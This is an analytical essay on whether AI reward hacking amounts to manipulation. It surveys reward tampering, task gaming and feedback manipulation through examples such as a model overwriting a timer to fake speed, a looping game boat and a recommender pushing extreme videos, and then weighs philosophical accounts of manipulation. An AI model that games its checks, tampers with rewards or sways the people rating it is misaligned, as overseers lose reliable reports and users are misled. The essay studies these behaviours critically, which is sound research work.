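# Is Reward Hacking a Form of Manipulation?

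## What "reward hacking" and "manipulating the reward" refer to

AI researchers use "reward hacking" to mean scoring well on a measure in a way that the people who set the measure did not want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points as long as its camera shows no mess can earn them by cleaning or by switching off the camera. Researchers often say that a robot that switches off its camera "manipulates" its reward, and they use the same verb for a system that earns points by flattering or misleading the person who awards them. It is unclear whether these are the same phenomenon, or whether either is manipulation in the sense that one person manipulates another. The answers depend largely on what a reward is and where it comes from.

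### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets a positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

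Training changes the robot's policy, the rule that takes in sensor readings and gives a probability for each available action. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less so. Over many rounds, the policy settles on whatever collects the most reward over time, or gets stuck on something that collects a fair amount. Language models go through the same procedure, except that the input is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Developers first train them on vast amounts of text from the internet, then use reinforcement learning to build particular skills such as mathematics and coding.

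The training algorithm uses the reward to determine which way to move the weights. This procedure works even if the system doesn't want the reward or represent it at all. So when researchers say that a system has an "incentive" for some behaviour, they may mean only that the behaviour raises its training reward. Whether some systems do come to aim at reward is a separate and disputed question.

The simplest source of reward is a program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world of rocks and diamonds in which the whole reward function fits on one line:

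reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

Game scores and tests that check whether code gives the right output work this way. Such programs take little computation to run, but they are narrow. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematical problem gives a lucky guess and a careful derivation the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness through a wide range of current training methods.

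Nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a helpful answer. Developers therefore show raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model then scores new answers with no person present. Training looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β × (how far the policy has moved from its starting version)

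Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of a penalty for departing from the earlier behaviour of the model being trained. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on a limited sample of answers, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike that sample. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge, in which case the reward doesn't account for problems the judge fails to detect.

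A person can also supply the reward directly, by rating what the system does or by reacting to it, as when a user clicks "like" on a post. Rating every step is seldom practical. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a system may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game, and that people are poor at giving numerical rewards, partly because their scores shift with how well the learner is currently doing. Users produce many clicks and likes, however, whether or not they mean them as ratings.

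All of these rewards are proxy rewards, meaning measures used in training as stand-ins for the true reward. The true reward would capture what the designers want, but usually nobody can write it down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines the gap between the two precisely. In its example of a cleaning robot, the proxy can be hacked when it ranks two sets of cleaned rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

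### A wide term from the start

Later work usually takes its definition of reward hacking from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper describes an objective with an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its running example is an office robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its vision, cover the messes with something it cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess. The first affects the robot's own sensor, the second changes the office, and the third prevents people from speaking to the robot, but the paper lists them together because they pose the same problem for the designer.

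They also noticed that when a human is in the reward loop, the system has an incentive "to coerce or harm them", much as a system that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. So the concept included influence on people from the beginning, but as coercion, which philosophers normally distinguish from manipulation.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, offered a term that does not mention reward. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and it covers the student who copies a classmate's homework as well as the robot. They had collected about 60 examples from AI research. AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, was admired for its ingenuity when it beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move no expert expected, but engineers may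 call it a hack when a robot finds an unexpected way to collect its points. Krakovna and her co-authors concede that they have no objective way to separate ingenuity from hacking, which matters for any comparison with manipulation. The label depends on what the designers wanted, so inspecting the system alone would not settle it.

Usage is still broad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one heading for both a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task and a language model that writes long responses because its reward model associates length with quality.

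### Four kinds of behaviour

Inside this wide term are at least four things that a reader does well to keep apart.

A system exploits a misspecified reward during training, when the training reward favours the unwanted behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting the block, the arm flipped it over, which put the bottom face on top. The program computed the reward exactly as its designers had written it.

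Task gaming is cheating on a task stated in the instructions, whether or not any training reward depends on it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a request for a haiku about nature that will be graded on its syllable structure and number of nature words. The reply is "tree" five times, then "sky", "river", "mountain" and "river", then "leaf" five times. The syllable structure is correct and every word comes from nature. A model can do this in ordinary use, after training has ended.

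Reward tampering means altering the process that computes, records or delivers the reward. Everitt and colleagues say this process includes the implemented reward function, the sensors or data that feed it, and often a way for the user to update that function. They give the example of a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making certain sequences of moves. A capable enough system could use the bug to raise its own score. Researchers also call reward tampering wireheading, and often compare it to laboratory rats that kept pressing a button to stimulate their pleasure centres through an electrode until they forgot to eat.

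Feedback manipulation is getting a higher reward by influencing the person whose judgement or reaction supplies it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is rewarded for satisfying its users. It could score well by giving good directions, but also by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

The border between reward hacking and manipulation is not sharp. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a series of posts on the causal foundations of safe AI, mention a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that leaves out key points. It is true both that the system exploited a flawed measure, the rater's judgement, and that the summary misled the rater. If a fixed reward model had scored the summary, only the first description would apply, because no person would have taken part in the scoring.

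### Two senses of "manipulate"

"Manipulate" can be a neutral word for handling or operating something, as when a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls. Roboticists often use it this way; the Lego experiment comes from a paper on "dexterous manipulation", meaning skilled handling of objects. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that to say one person manipulated another is commonly to criticise the manipulator. Its examples of manipulation include guilt trips, exaggeration, and making someone doubt her own judgment.

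The literature on reward switches between the two senses without marking the change. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes manipulating the memory register that holds the reward signal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an objective always has some physical form, either a function stored on a computer or preferences in a human head, and that a system in the real world could "manipulate" either. "Manipulating the reward" can therefore mean changing computer memory or changing a person's preferences. The two are equivalent for an engineer who wants the objective left alone, but that doesn't settle whether changing someone's preferences wrongs them.

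### Whether one term should cover all of it

Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" as an umbrella term for wordiness, flattery, invented reasoning and tampering because they see all of these as ways to exploit the gap between the score an output would get from the developers' true objective and the score the evaluator gives it. They sort the cases by what the system exploits: surface features that go along with high scores, shortcuts that the evaluator cannot tell from honest work, the evaluator itself, or the surrounding tools and tests. "Judge manipulation" falls under exploiting the evaluator, but the evaluators are mostly reward models, AI judges and grading rubrics, so what gets manipulated is largely software. Telling people what they want to hear is classed under surface features instead. The ordinary meaning of "manipulation" would suggest nearly the reverse, with the word applied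 to flattering people rather than to exploiting software.

Ward and colleagues refer to "the manipulation part of reward hacking". They reason that a person has to see what a system does before rating it, so the system's behaviour can affect the person's mood or preferences, which in turn affect the rating. A system trained to raise the rating may therefore gain by influencing the person. They add that it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative. This caution is needed because, as Everitt and colleagues say of causal diagrams, an incentive can be ruled out if there is no causal path, but finding a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

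Even people who work together have classified swaying users inconsistently. Tom Everitt co-wrote the 2020 post on specification gaming, the 2021 paper on tampering and the posts with Ward. The two earlier works treat swaying users as reward tampering, and the 2021 paper expressly excludes gaming a reward function from that category. The posts with Ward treat swaying users as a kind of misspecified reward.

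*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also classifies interference with human feedback as tampering, and gives a practical reason for separating tampering from gaming. A better reward model should in principle fix gaming, whereas tampering requires protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback. Neither remedy fits the swayed user very well, because a more accurate model of her preferences would record the shifted ones, and protecting the feedback would require protecting the user herself.

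The LessWrong post on the confusion objects to using one term for both exploiting a misspecified reward and gaming a task. The claim that a model exploits a misspecified reward involves the model, the reward function that trained it, and the reward its developers would have preferred, so nobody can diagnose this from behaviour alone. Task gaming is visible in the behaviour, whatever caused it. The two often coincide, but the post gives cases of each without the other. A reward model may reinforce the word "genuinely" more than anyone intended, which no one would call cheating on a task. Models have also learned to cheat from training on documents that merely discuss reward hacking, and even from training in which every outcome label was correct. Anyone who uses one name for both will be tempted to infer a faulty training reward from a cheating model, and may then fix the wrong thing. The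 post allows that the distinction would nearly vanish in a reward seeker, a system that aims at reward itself.

Alex Turner draws a different distinction in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, arguing that the 2016 definition conflated gaming a specification with action aimed at the reward signal itself. A commenter replied with an example in which a model was told to make a function run fast and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The example raises the question of whether the timer is part of the reward function or an input to it, like a camera. Another commenter thought it was an input but admitted that there would be edge cases. Everitt and colleagues would count corrupting an input as tampering too, so calling the timer an input does not rule out tampering.

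The objection to using "reward hacking" as an umbrella term seems right about causes. The term adequately describes what has gone wrong from the designer's side, but it doesn't specify how the behaviour arose or whether anybody was manipulated.

### Three questions in one

Whether reward hacking is a form of manipulation depends partly on whether the two have the same cause in training and whether they are the same kind of behaviour. There is some reason to expect a shared cause, since a reward that depends on human approval can reinforce flattery by the same mechanism that reinforced flipping the block in the Lego case, but task gaming shows that cheating can have other origins. As for the kind of behaviour, manipulation needs a person whose beliefs, feelings or choices it influences, and philosophers disagree about what more it needs, such as whether the influence must be hidden or intended.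 It is hard to find such a person in the Lego case, unless one counts the engineer who later trusts the score.

The remaining question is whether reward hacking and manipulation are the same kind of wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates identifying manipulation from explaining when and why it is immoral, and that separation is useful here. Suppose a salesman enters false sales in the ledger one day and plays on a lonely customer's fears to close a real sale on another. He does both for the commission, but he manipulates only the customer. His employer has a different complaint, which is that he falsified the records.

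## What makes an influence manipulative, and whether it must be intended

Philosophers mostly agree on examples of manipulation, such as a salesman playing on a lonely customer's fears, but disagree about what the examples have in common. They usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves her no reasonable alternative. A good definition should distinguish manipulation from both, and from harmless influences that are neither, such as dressing well for a job interview. Most of the definitions below were meant for people, and they diverge when applied to machines, mainly because some require the manipulator to intend something.

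### Getting round a person's reason

One natural idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and viewers buy a drink without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that, but if it did, it would be a clear case of manipulation.

Few ordinary manipulators come close to this. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. His strategy depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

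A defender of the idea can say instead that manipulation subverts reasoning. This covers another of Gorin's cases, in which a doctor thinks it futile to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, and she turns it down. She would have insisted on it if he had said that 90 per cent survive.

But Gorin also describes James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. James presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James used only arguments, and Jacques reasoned correctly from what he already believed.

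One might object that the suicide was still unreasonable, because Jacques should not have let abstract arguments move him to it. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, gives a milder example that avoids this objection. A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, purely because such arguments win votes. Not everyone will call this manipulation, but anyone who does has to locate it in the politician's attitude, since the voters come to believe something reasonable for good reasons.

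A more popular version of the idea is that manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is hidden, in this sense, if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. The definition fits the doctor's choice of statistic well. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are normally done in the open.

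However, some manipulation is open too. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terribly guilty and cancels. Mike's pressure works even though Janice may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds an online case of his own, in which an expert in targeted advertising starts to see adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands how the targeting works and why the company does it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

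Klenk also gives an argument that does not rest on intuitions about examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who tries to exploit a buyer's pride is not manipulating her when she notices. Whether he manipulates her would then depend on how alert she is, when it ought to depend on what he does. Buyers could also prevent manipulation by paying more attention, which would make victims partly responsible for it. One could reply that manipulation only requires an attempt to hide the influence. Klenk concedes that this would meet the objection, but notes that Susser and his co-authors reject this weaker definition. It would also not cover Mike's case, because he isn't trying to hide anything.

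### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator adjusts in another person. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to those relevant to her situation. Desires should fit what she believes she has reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and draw her attention to what matters most. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these ideals. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants false suspicions about Othello's wife through insinuation and irrelevant evidence, then exploits the resulting jealousy.

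Noggle discusses a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway. The students had trained Skinner by reward, much as developers train an AI system. Noggle regards this as manipulation because the training gave Skinner a desire to move towards the door without giving him any belief that he had a reason to.

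The account must specify whose ideals count. Noggle chooses the manipulator's, partly because people often disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. Lying is similar, since a liar asserts what he himself believes to be false. But the choice has odd results. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so he is improving her emotions by his own standards and, on this account, is not manipulating her.

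Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, pushes this further with the example of Egon, a narcissist who sincerely believes that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him. Egon lies and plays on people's feelings to get what he wants, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal, so by that standard he could never count as a manipulator. Werner compares him with Barnhill's example of Maria, a narcissist who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people. An AI system may well be in Maria's position. If it has no view of how a user ought to think or feel, it cannot try to make her fall short of that view, however badly it misleads her.

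Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but adds that the influence typically goes against the target's self-interest. She also thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the manipulator's standards and sometimes by better ones. Other philosophers use objective standards throughout. Objective standards would resolve the Egon case and would let a machine with no standards of its own count as manipulative, provided someone can say what the right standards are.

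Klenk uses a different kind of case against the trickery account, and objective standards do not help with it. Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. This is emotional blackmail, and most people would call it manipulation. But Carola need not believe anything false. If Mark means what he says, she now has a real reason to eat the lunch, and her alarm is entirely appropriate. Noggle can explain some milder cases, such as a man who sulks so that his friend will give too much weight to his choice of restaurant, but it is harder to see what mistake Carola has made.

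### Pressure

Mark's behaviour is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose 1986 book on informed consent discusses a patient who is unsure about a drug. His physician makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses it. He isn't convinced he needs the drug, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't persuaded him, but she hasn't forced him either, since he could have refused without overwhelming difficulty. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such in-between cases manipulation.

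This makes the border with coercion a matter of degree. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who held a similar view, put the border where incentives become so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A threat to publish someone's secrets might be manipulation or coercion, depending on the secrets.

But manipulation doesn't require pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without putting any on him. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure accept this, and claim only that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation.

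The simplest response is to define manipulation as influence by trickery or by pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something close to this in 1978, when he defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A two-part definition covers the examples better than either part alone, but it doesn't explain why one word should cover two such different things. Philosophers have therefore looked for something that trickery and pressure share.

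### What trickery and pressure might share

Noggle later answered, in a 2025 book, that trickery and pressure both work by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while pressure leads her to make an akratic choice, one that goes against her own judgement of what is best. A parent makes this second kind of mistake when she gives in to a child who nags for a phone, knowing it to be a bad idea.

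Not all manipulative pressure probably works this way, and Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether it does. The physician's patient may have sensibly judged that a good relationship with his doctor was worth taking a course of tablets. He would then be acting on his best judgement, without the mistake that the account requires. The same is true of Carola if she decides that a bad lunch is better than the risk that Mark will hurt himself.

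Klenk looks for the common factor in the manipulator. On his view, a person manipulates someone if she aims to get him to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons he may have for it. She may care a good deal whether he has such reasons, but she doesn't care whether her method will help him see them. Klenk first called this carelessness, but the word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) renames the account the indifference view.

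This explains the cases that were problems for the other accounts. Mark threatens Carola because threats work on her, and the politician would drop her good arguments as soon as bad ones won more votes. Klenk compares manipulators to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitters, people who talk without caring whether what they say is true.

The view's weakness is its breadth. Someone who dresses up for a first date chooses her clothes to make an impression, not to reveal reasons, so she would count as a manipulator. So would many parents of small children. Klenk accepts this about parents and says that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. He also allows that coercion may turn out to be a form of manipulation. These positions are consistent, but they give up much of the word's ordinary meaning, because people usually use it as a criticism.

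The view's breadth is a particular problem when it is applied to machines. A chatbot that gives clear and honest reasons, but only because training rewarded such answers, would seem to resemble the politician with the good arguments. Klenk himself says that the view risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and he calls this a key challenge.

Cohen doubts that any definition will succeed. In a 2025 book, he argues that "manipulation" is a cluster concept, meaning that things fall under it to the degree that they resemble clear examples. A metaphor he calls mechanification unites the cluster. It is the idea of operating a person as if she were a mechanism. An influence fits the metaphor better the more of certain features it has, though no single feature is required. These features include an intention to influence someone in this way, getting into her head, exploiting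 her weaknesses, a lack of transparency, effects she does not want, and a departure from what one would expect in the situation.

Iago's treatment of Othello has nearly all of these features. On Cohen's account, an AI system that had most of them but lacked the intention would be a less central case of manipulation. Cohen's metaphor also connects the two senses of "manipulate", since manipulating a person means treating her somewhat as a pilot treats the controls of an aircraft. But the account gives little help with disputed cases, because two people can agree on which features are present and still disagree about whether there are enough of them. Cohen also counts much innocent behaviour as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. His concept, like Klenk's, is broader and less negative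 than the ordinary one.

No account of manipulation classifies every example correctly, but trickery and pressure cover most of what people complain about when they complain of manipulation. It is therefore reasonable to look for those two in a disputed case and to treat indifference as a separate matter.

### Working on the rules instead of the person

Another of Rudinow's examples is closer to reward hacking than anything discussed so far. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in with such a request. The man has got the psychiatrist to do what he wanted without tricking her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this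 as gaming the system.

Philosophers disagree about whether he manipulated the psychiatrist. The political scientist William Riker used the word "manipulation" for tactics of this kind, such as redrawing electoral districts or adding an amendment designed to sink a bill. In the 1996 paper, Noggle prefers to call such tactics "manoeuvring". He compares the difference to that between herding cattle, where the herder changes the animals' surroundings, and riding a horse, where the rider controls the animal itself.

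A developer who has committed herself to a faulty measure is in something like the psychiatrist's position. If a robot finds a way to score points without doing its job, the training algorithm keeps rewarding it under the rule she set, even if she can see what is happening. This might be manipulation on Riker's broad usage, but it is not on Noggle's, because the robot has done nothing to her beliefs, desires or emotions. The broad usage would count any clever use of a rule as manipulation of whoever has to follow it, and would mostly erase the difference between the officer and the psychiatrist. It seems better to keep the word for influence that works through a person's mind.

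### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator must aim to get another person to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. She treats this recklessness as showing too little concern for the other person as an agent, someone who makes up her own mind. He need not want to lead her astray or be aware of his aim. Iago knows what he is doing and wants Othello to go wrong, but if manipulation always required that much, it would be rare, and machines could probably be left out of the discussion.

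Kate Manne supports the last point with a character called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to the relatives she feels neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but Manne finds it plausible that the presents are a manipulative attempt to do so. She later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Those who think manipulation must be more deliberate can deny that Joan is manipulative. That reply is less attractive in light of the fact that children often seem manipulative well before they can form elaborate plans about other people's states of mind.

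Joan's case shows that manipulation may not need a conscious intention, but it leaves open whether manipulation needs an aim. Her presents seem manipulative because, at some level, she gives them to make people feel guilty, and she would presumably give fewer if her relatives already felt guilty enough. If she were merely generous and her relatives felt guilty for reasons of their own, nobody would call her manipulative.

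Barnhill and Allen Wood go further than Baron and Manne. Barnhill leaves open whether manipulation has to be intentional, and Wood accepts that there can be manipulation without a manipulator. If Wood is right, a system's users could be manipulated even if neither the system nor its makers were manipulators.

### Machines and the explanatory condition

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson dealt with machines directly in a 2022 chapter, *Manipulative Machines*, and restated their argument in a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* In the post they imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows American users of every political persuasion extreme right-wing videos that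 call for insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some users sympathise, while others are repelled but cannot stop watching. Something seems to have manipulated at least the second group, and there are three ways to make sense of that.

One option is to say that people who call an algorithm manipulative are loosely describing the people behind it. This works when a company designs a product to hook its users, but it fails here because the engineer expected the algorithm to find videos that people already wanted to see and did not foresee what it would actually do.

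Another option is to say that the algorithm has intentions of its own. Pepp and her co-authors think algorithms of this sort do not seem to have any. More capable systems may be different, and there is a formal test of intent that does not depend on consciousness. But it would be strange if the imaginary algorithm could not manipulate its users merely because it was too simple to have intentions.

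The remaining option is to drop intention from the definition. A machine would then manipulate someone if it influenced her beliefs, emotions or desires in a way that made them fall short of some ideal, for instance by bypassing her rational decision-making. The Instagram algorithm does this, because it keeps people watching by provoking strong reactions, without ever prompting them to consider whether they want to watch.

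Without a further condition, however, this covers far too much. For example, Daniel has been sober for three months and recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and feels a sudden urge to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has changed Daniel's desires in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger has not manipulated him. The 2022 chapter has a similar example in which a streak of mud frightens a woman, Jane.

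Pepp and her co-authors therefore add an explanatory condition. A behaviour or feature is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's looks are not explained by their effect on Daniel, and the mud is not there because it frightens people. The algorithm, by contrast, shows extreme videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

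The condition fits training by reward well. If a behaviour earned a high reward by influencing people, that influence is part of why the system now does it. Nobody had to plan this, and the system does not need to represent its users. When humans manipulate, an intention usually explains the behaviour in the same way. Joan meets the condition because her wish to make her relatives feel guilty helps explain the presents, whether or not she is aware of the wish.

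### Whether the condition is too weak

A condition for manipulation that simple machines can meet may be too broad. A fire alarm makes people jump up before they can think, and its makers made it shrill for that reason. A newborn's cry has a similar effect on parents, and presumably evolved partly because of it. In both cases the behaviour or feature exists because of its influence, and the influence is quicker than reasoning, but it would be odd to say that an alarm or a hungry baby manipulates anyone.

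Pepp and her co-authors could reply that neither of these subverts rational decision-making, since the people affected would agree on reflection that they had good reason to get up. That is probably right, but it means that the explanatory condition only rules out accidents. The idea of bypassing reason must then separate manipulation from harmless influence, and Gorin and others have found many difficulties in that idea.

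The word "partly" is also vague. Some of the text that language models learn from is manipulative, and they can reproduce it. Suppose a model writes a message that makes the reader feel guilty, simply because its training text contained many such messages. People wrote those messages because guilt works on people, so the effect of guilt is part of the explanation for the model's message. But the connection is indirect, and nothing in the model's own training favoured messages that worked over messages that didn't. Whether this meets the condition depends on how direct the explanation has to be, which the brief statement of the condition in the Cardiff University post does not specify.

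These problems count against treating the condition as a complete definition, but it is useful as one requirement among others, and researchers can investigate whether it is met. If they change the training reward so that influencing people no longer increases it, and the behaviour disappears, they have good evidence that the influence explained the behaviour.

### Four axes from AI research

AI researchers have instead started from what they could measure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is concerned with manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. It describes four axes on which definitions of manipulation vary (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) rather than offering a single definition.

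Carroll and colleagues connect the incentive axis, which is about training reward, with definitions in which the manipulator benefits. They also connect it with the account of manipulation as pressure, since someone who applies pressure wants something from the target. This second connection is loose, because pressure is only one way of getting a person to act, and an influencer can stand to gain from other methods too. Iago, for example, had plenty to gain from manipulating Othello and used no pressure.

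The incentive axis is closer to the explanatory condition, though the two can differ. Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive is not enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it if the data or training are insufficient. Nor is an incentive necessary, since an untrained system with random weights could in principle behave in a highly manipulative way by chance. The explanatory condition excludes that system, because its effect on people does not explain its behaviour. It also excludes a trained system that has an incentive but has not acted on it. Roughly, a system meets the condition when there was an incentive and training led the system to act on it.

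The intent axis is meant to separate chance from a systematic pattern. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about the system's mind or moral status. The axis corresponds to the dispute about how much a manipulator must intend. Carroll and colleagues cite Susser and his co-authors, who define manipulation as intentional, and Baron, whose requirement is looser.

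Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. This is a graded version of the hidden-influence account. It is hard to apply to AI because hardly anyone understands how these systems work, so almost everything they do may count as covert to some extent. Asking users whether they noticed any influence is also unreliable, because they may be mistaken about the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

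None of the main philosophical accounts defines manipulation by harm alone. Barnhill comes closest, adding to the trickery account that the influence typically goes against the target's self-interest. One way to measure harm is to ask whether the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted. This requires estimating how she would have changed without the system, since people change anyway, often for the better. Some influences that look manipulative are beneficial. For example, more people become organ donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, largely because changing a default takes effort.

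The axes leave out how the influence works on the person. Imagine a companion app that tells a user who wants to log off that it will be miserable without her and that a real friend would stay. Its purpose is obvious to her. She stays for ten minutes, feels bad, and suffers no lasting harm. The app scores low on covertness and fairly low on harm. It may score high on incentive and intent, but so might an app that helps people learn a language by giving them good reasons to practise. Only the companion app uses emotional pressure, which none of the axes measures.

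Indifference to reasons also has no axis of its own, although it comes up in the discussion of Baron. The four axes are therefore more useful for describing a behaviour's causes and effects than for judging whether it was manipulative.

### Questions to put to the cases

The accounts suggest five questions to ask about any system that scores well in a way its designers did not want.

- Does the behaviour influence a person? The influence has to work through her beliefs, feelings or choices. Changing a number in a computer's memory does not count, and neither does exploiting a rule that she is bound to follow.
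- Does the behaviour occur because of that influence? This is the explanatory condition. The answer depends on how the system came to behave as it does, including whether a person or a piece of software gave the reward during training.
- Does it work by trickery or by pressure? Trickery means giving someone a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a distorted sense of what matters. Pressure means making it costly or unpleasant for her to refuse.
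- Does the system intend the influence? It might plan to change what someone thinks, or it might have a habit that happens to do so because such habits scored well.
- Is it indifferent to the person's reasons? The test is whether it would have acted differently if its method had not helped her to see them.

Philosophers disagree about which answers make an influence manipulative. Baron would require some form of intent, conscious or not. Pepp and her co-authors would call an influence manipulative without intent if it bypassed the person's reasoning and helped to explain the behaviour. For Klenk, the third question hardly matters, because a purposeful influence that is indifferent to the person's reasons is already manipulative. Nearly all of them would rule out manipulation if the answer to the first question were no, and the example of a boat in a video game raises that question.

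## A boat that circles for points and a robot hand that seems to grasp

When a system scores well in a way nobody wanted, whether it influences anyone can depend on who or what keeps the score. Two early OpenAI experiments make a good comparison because the systems learned in much the same way. A game program scored a simulated boat in work published in December 2016, and people judged a simulated robot hand in work from June 2017. Both experiments date from a time when researchers tested reinforcement learning mostly on games and simulated robots, and neither system used language.

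### The boat in the lagoon

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark for racing games. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

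The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

Training counted only points, so the agent had no other measure of success to neglect. Clark and Amodei write that the faulty reward encouraged it to put reward above other measures of success, but that description would better fit a human player who knows what a race is for and decides to collect points instead. Dharna and colleagues draw this contrast with human players, who can rank several goals. They add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon.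 The fault was therefore hard to find by reading the scoring rule alone.

In the post on specification gaming by Krakovna and her co-authors, DeepMind (2020) connects the circling with a general problem about shaping rewards, which are rewards for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In its simplest form, a potential-based reward assigns a value Φ to every position and depends only on the change in that value:

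reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

If Φ measured progress along the course, a boat would gain reward by moving forward and lose the same amount by moving back. After one lap of the lagoon, it would be back where it started and its rewards would add up to zero. The targets in CoastRunners instead gave the boat points on every lap and never took any away.

### When a reward can be hacked

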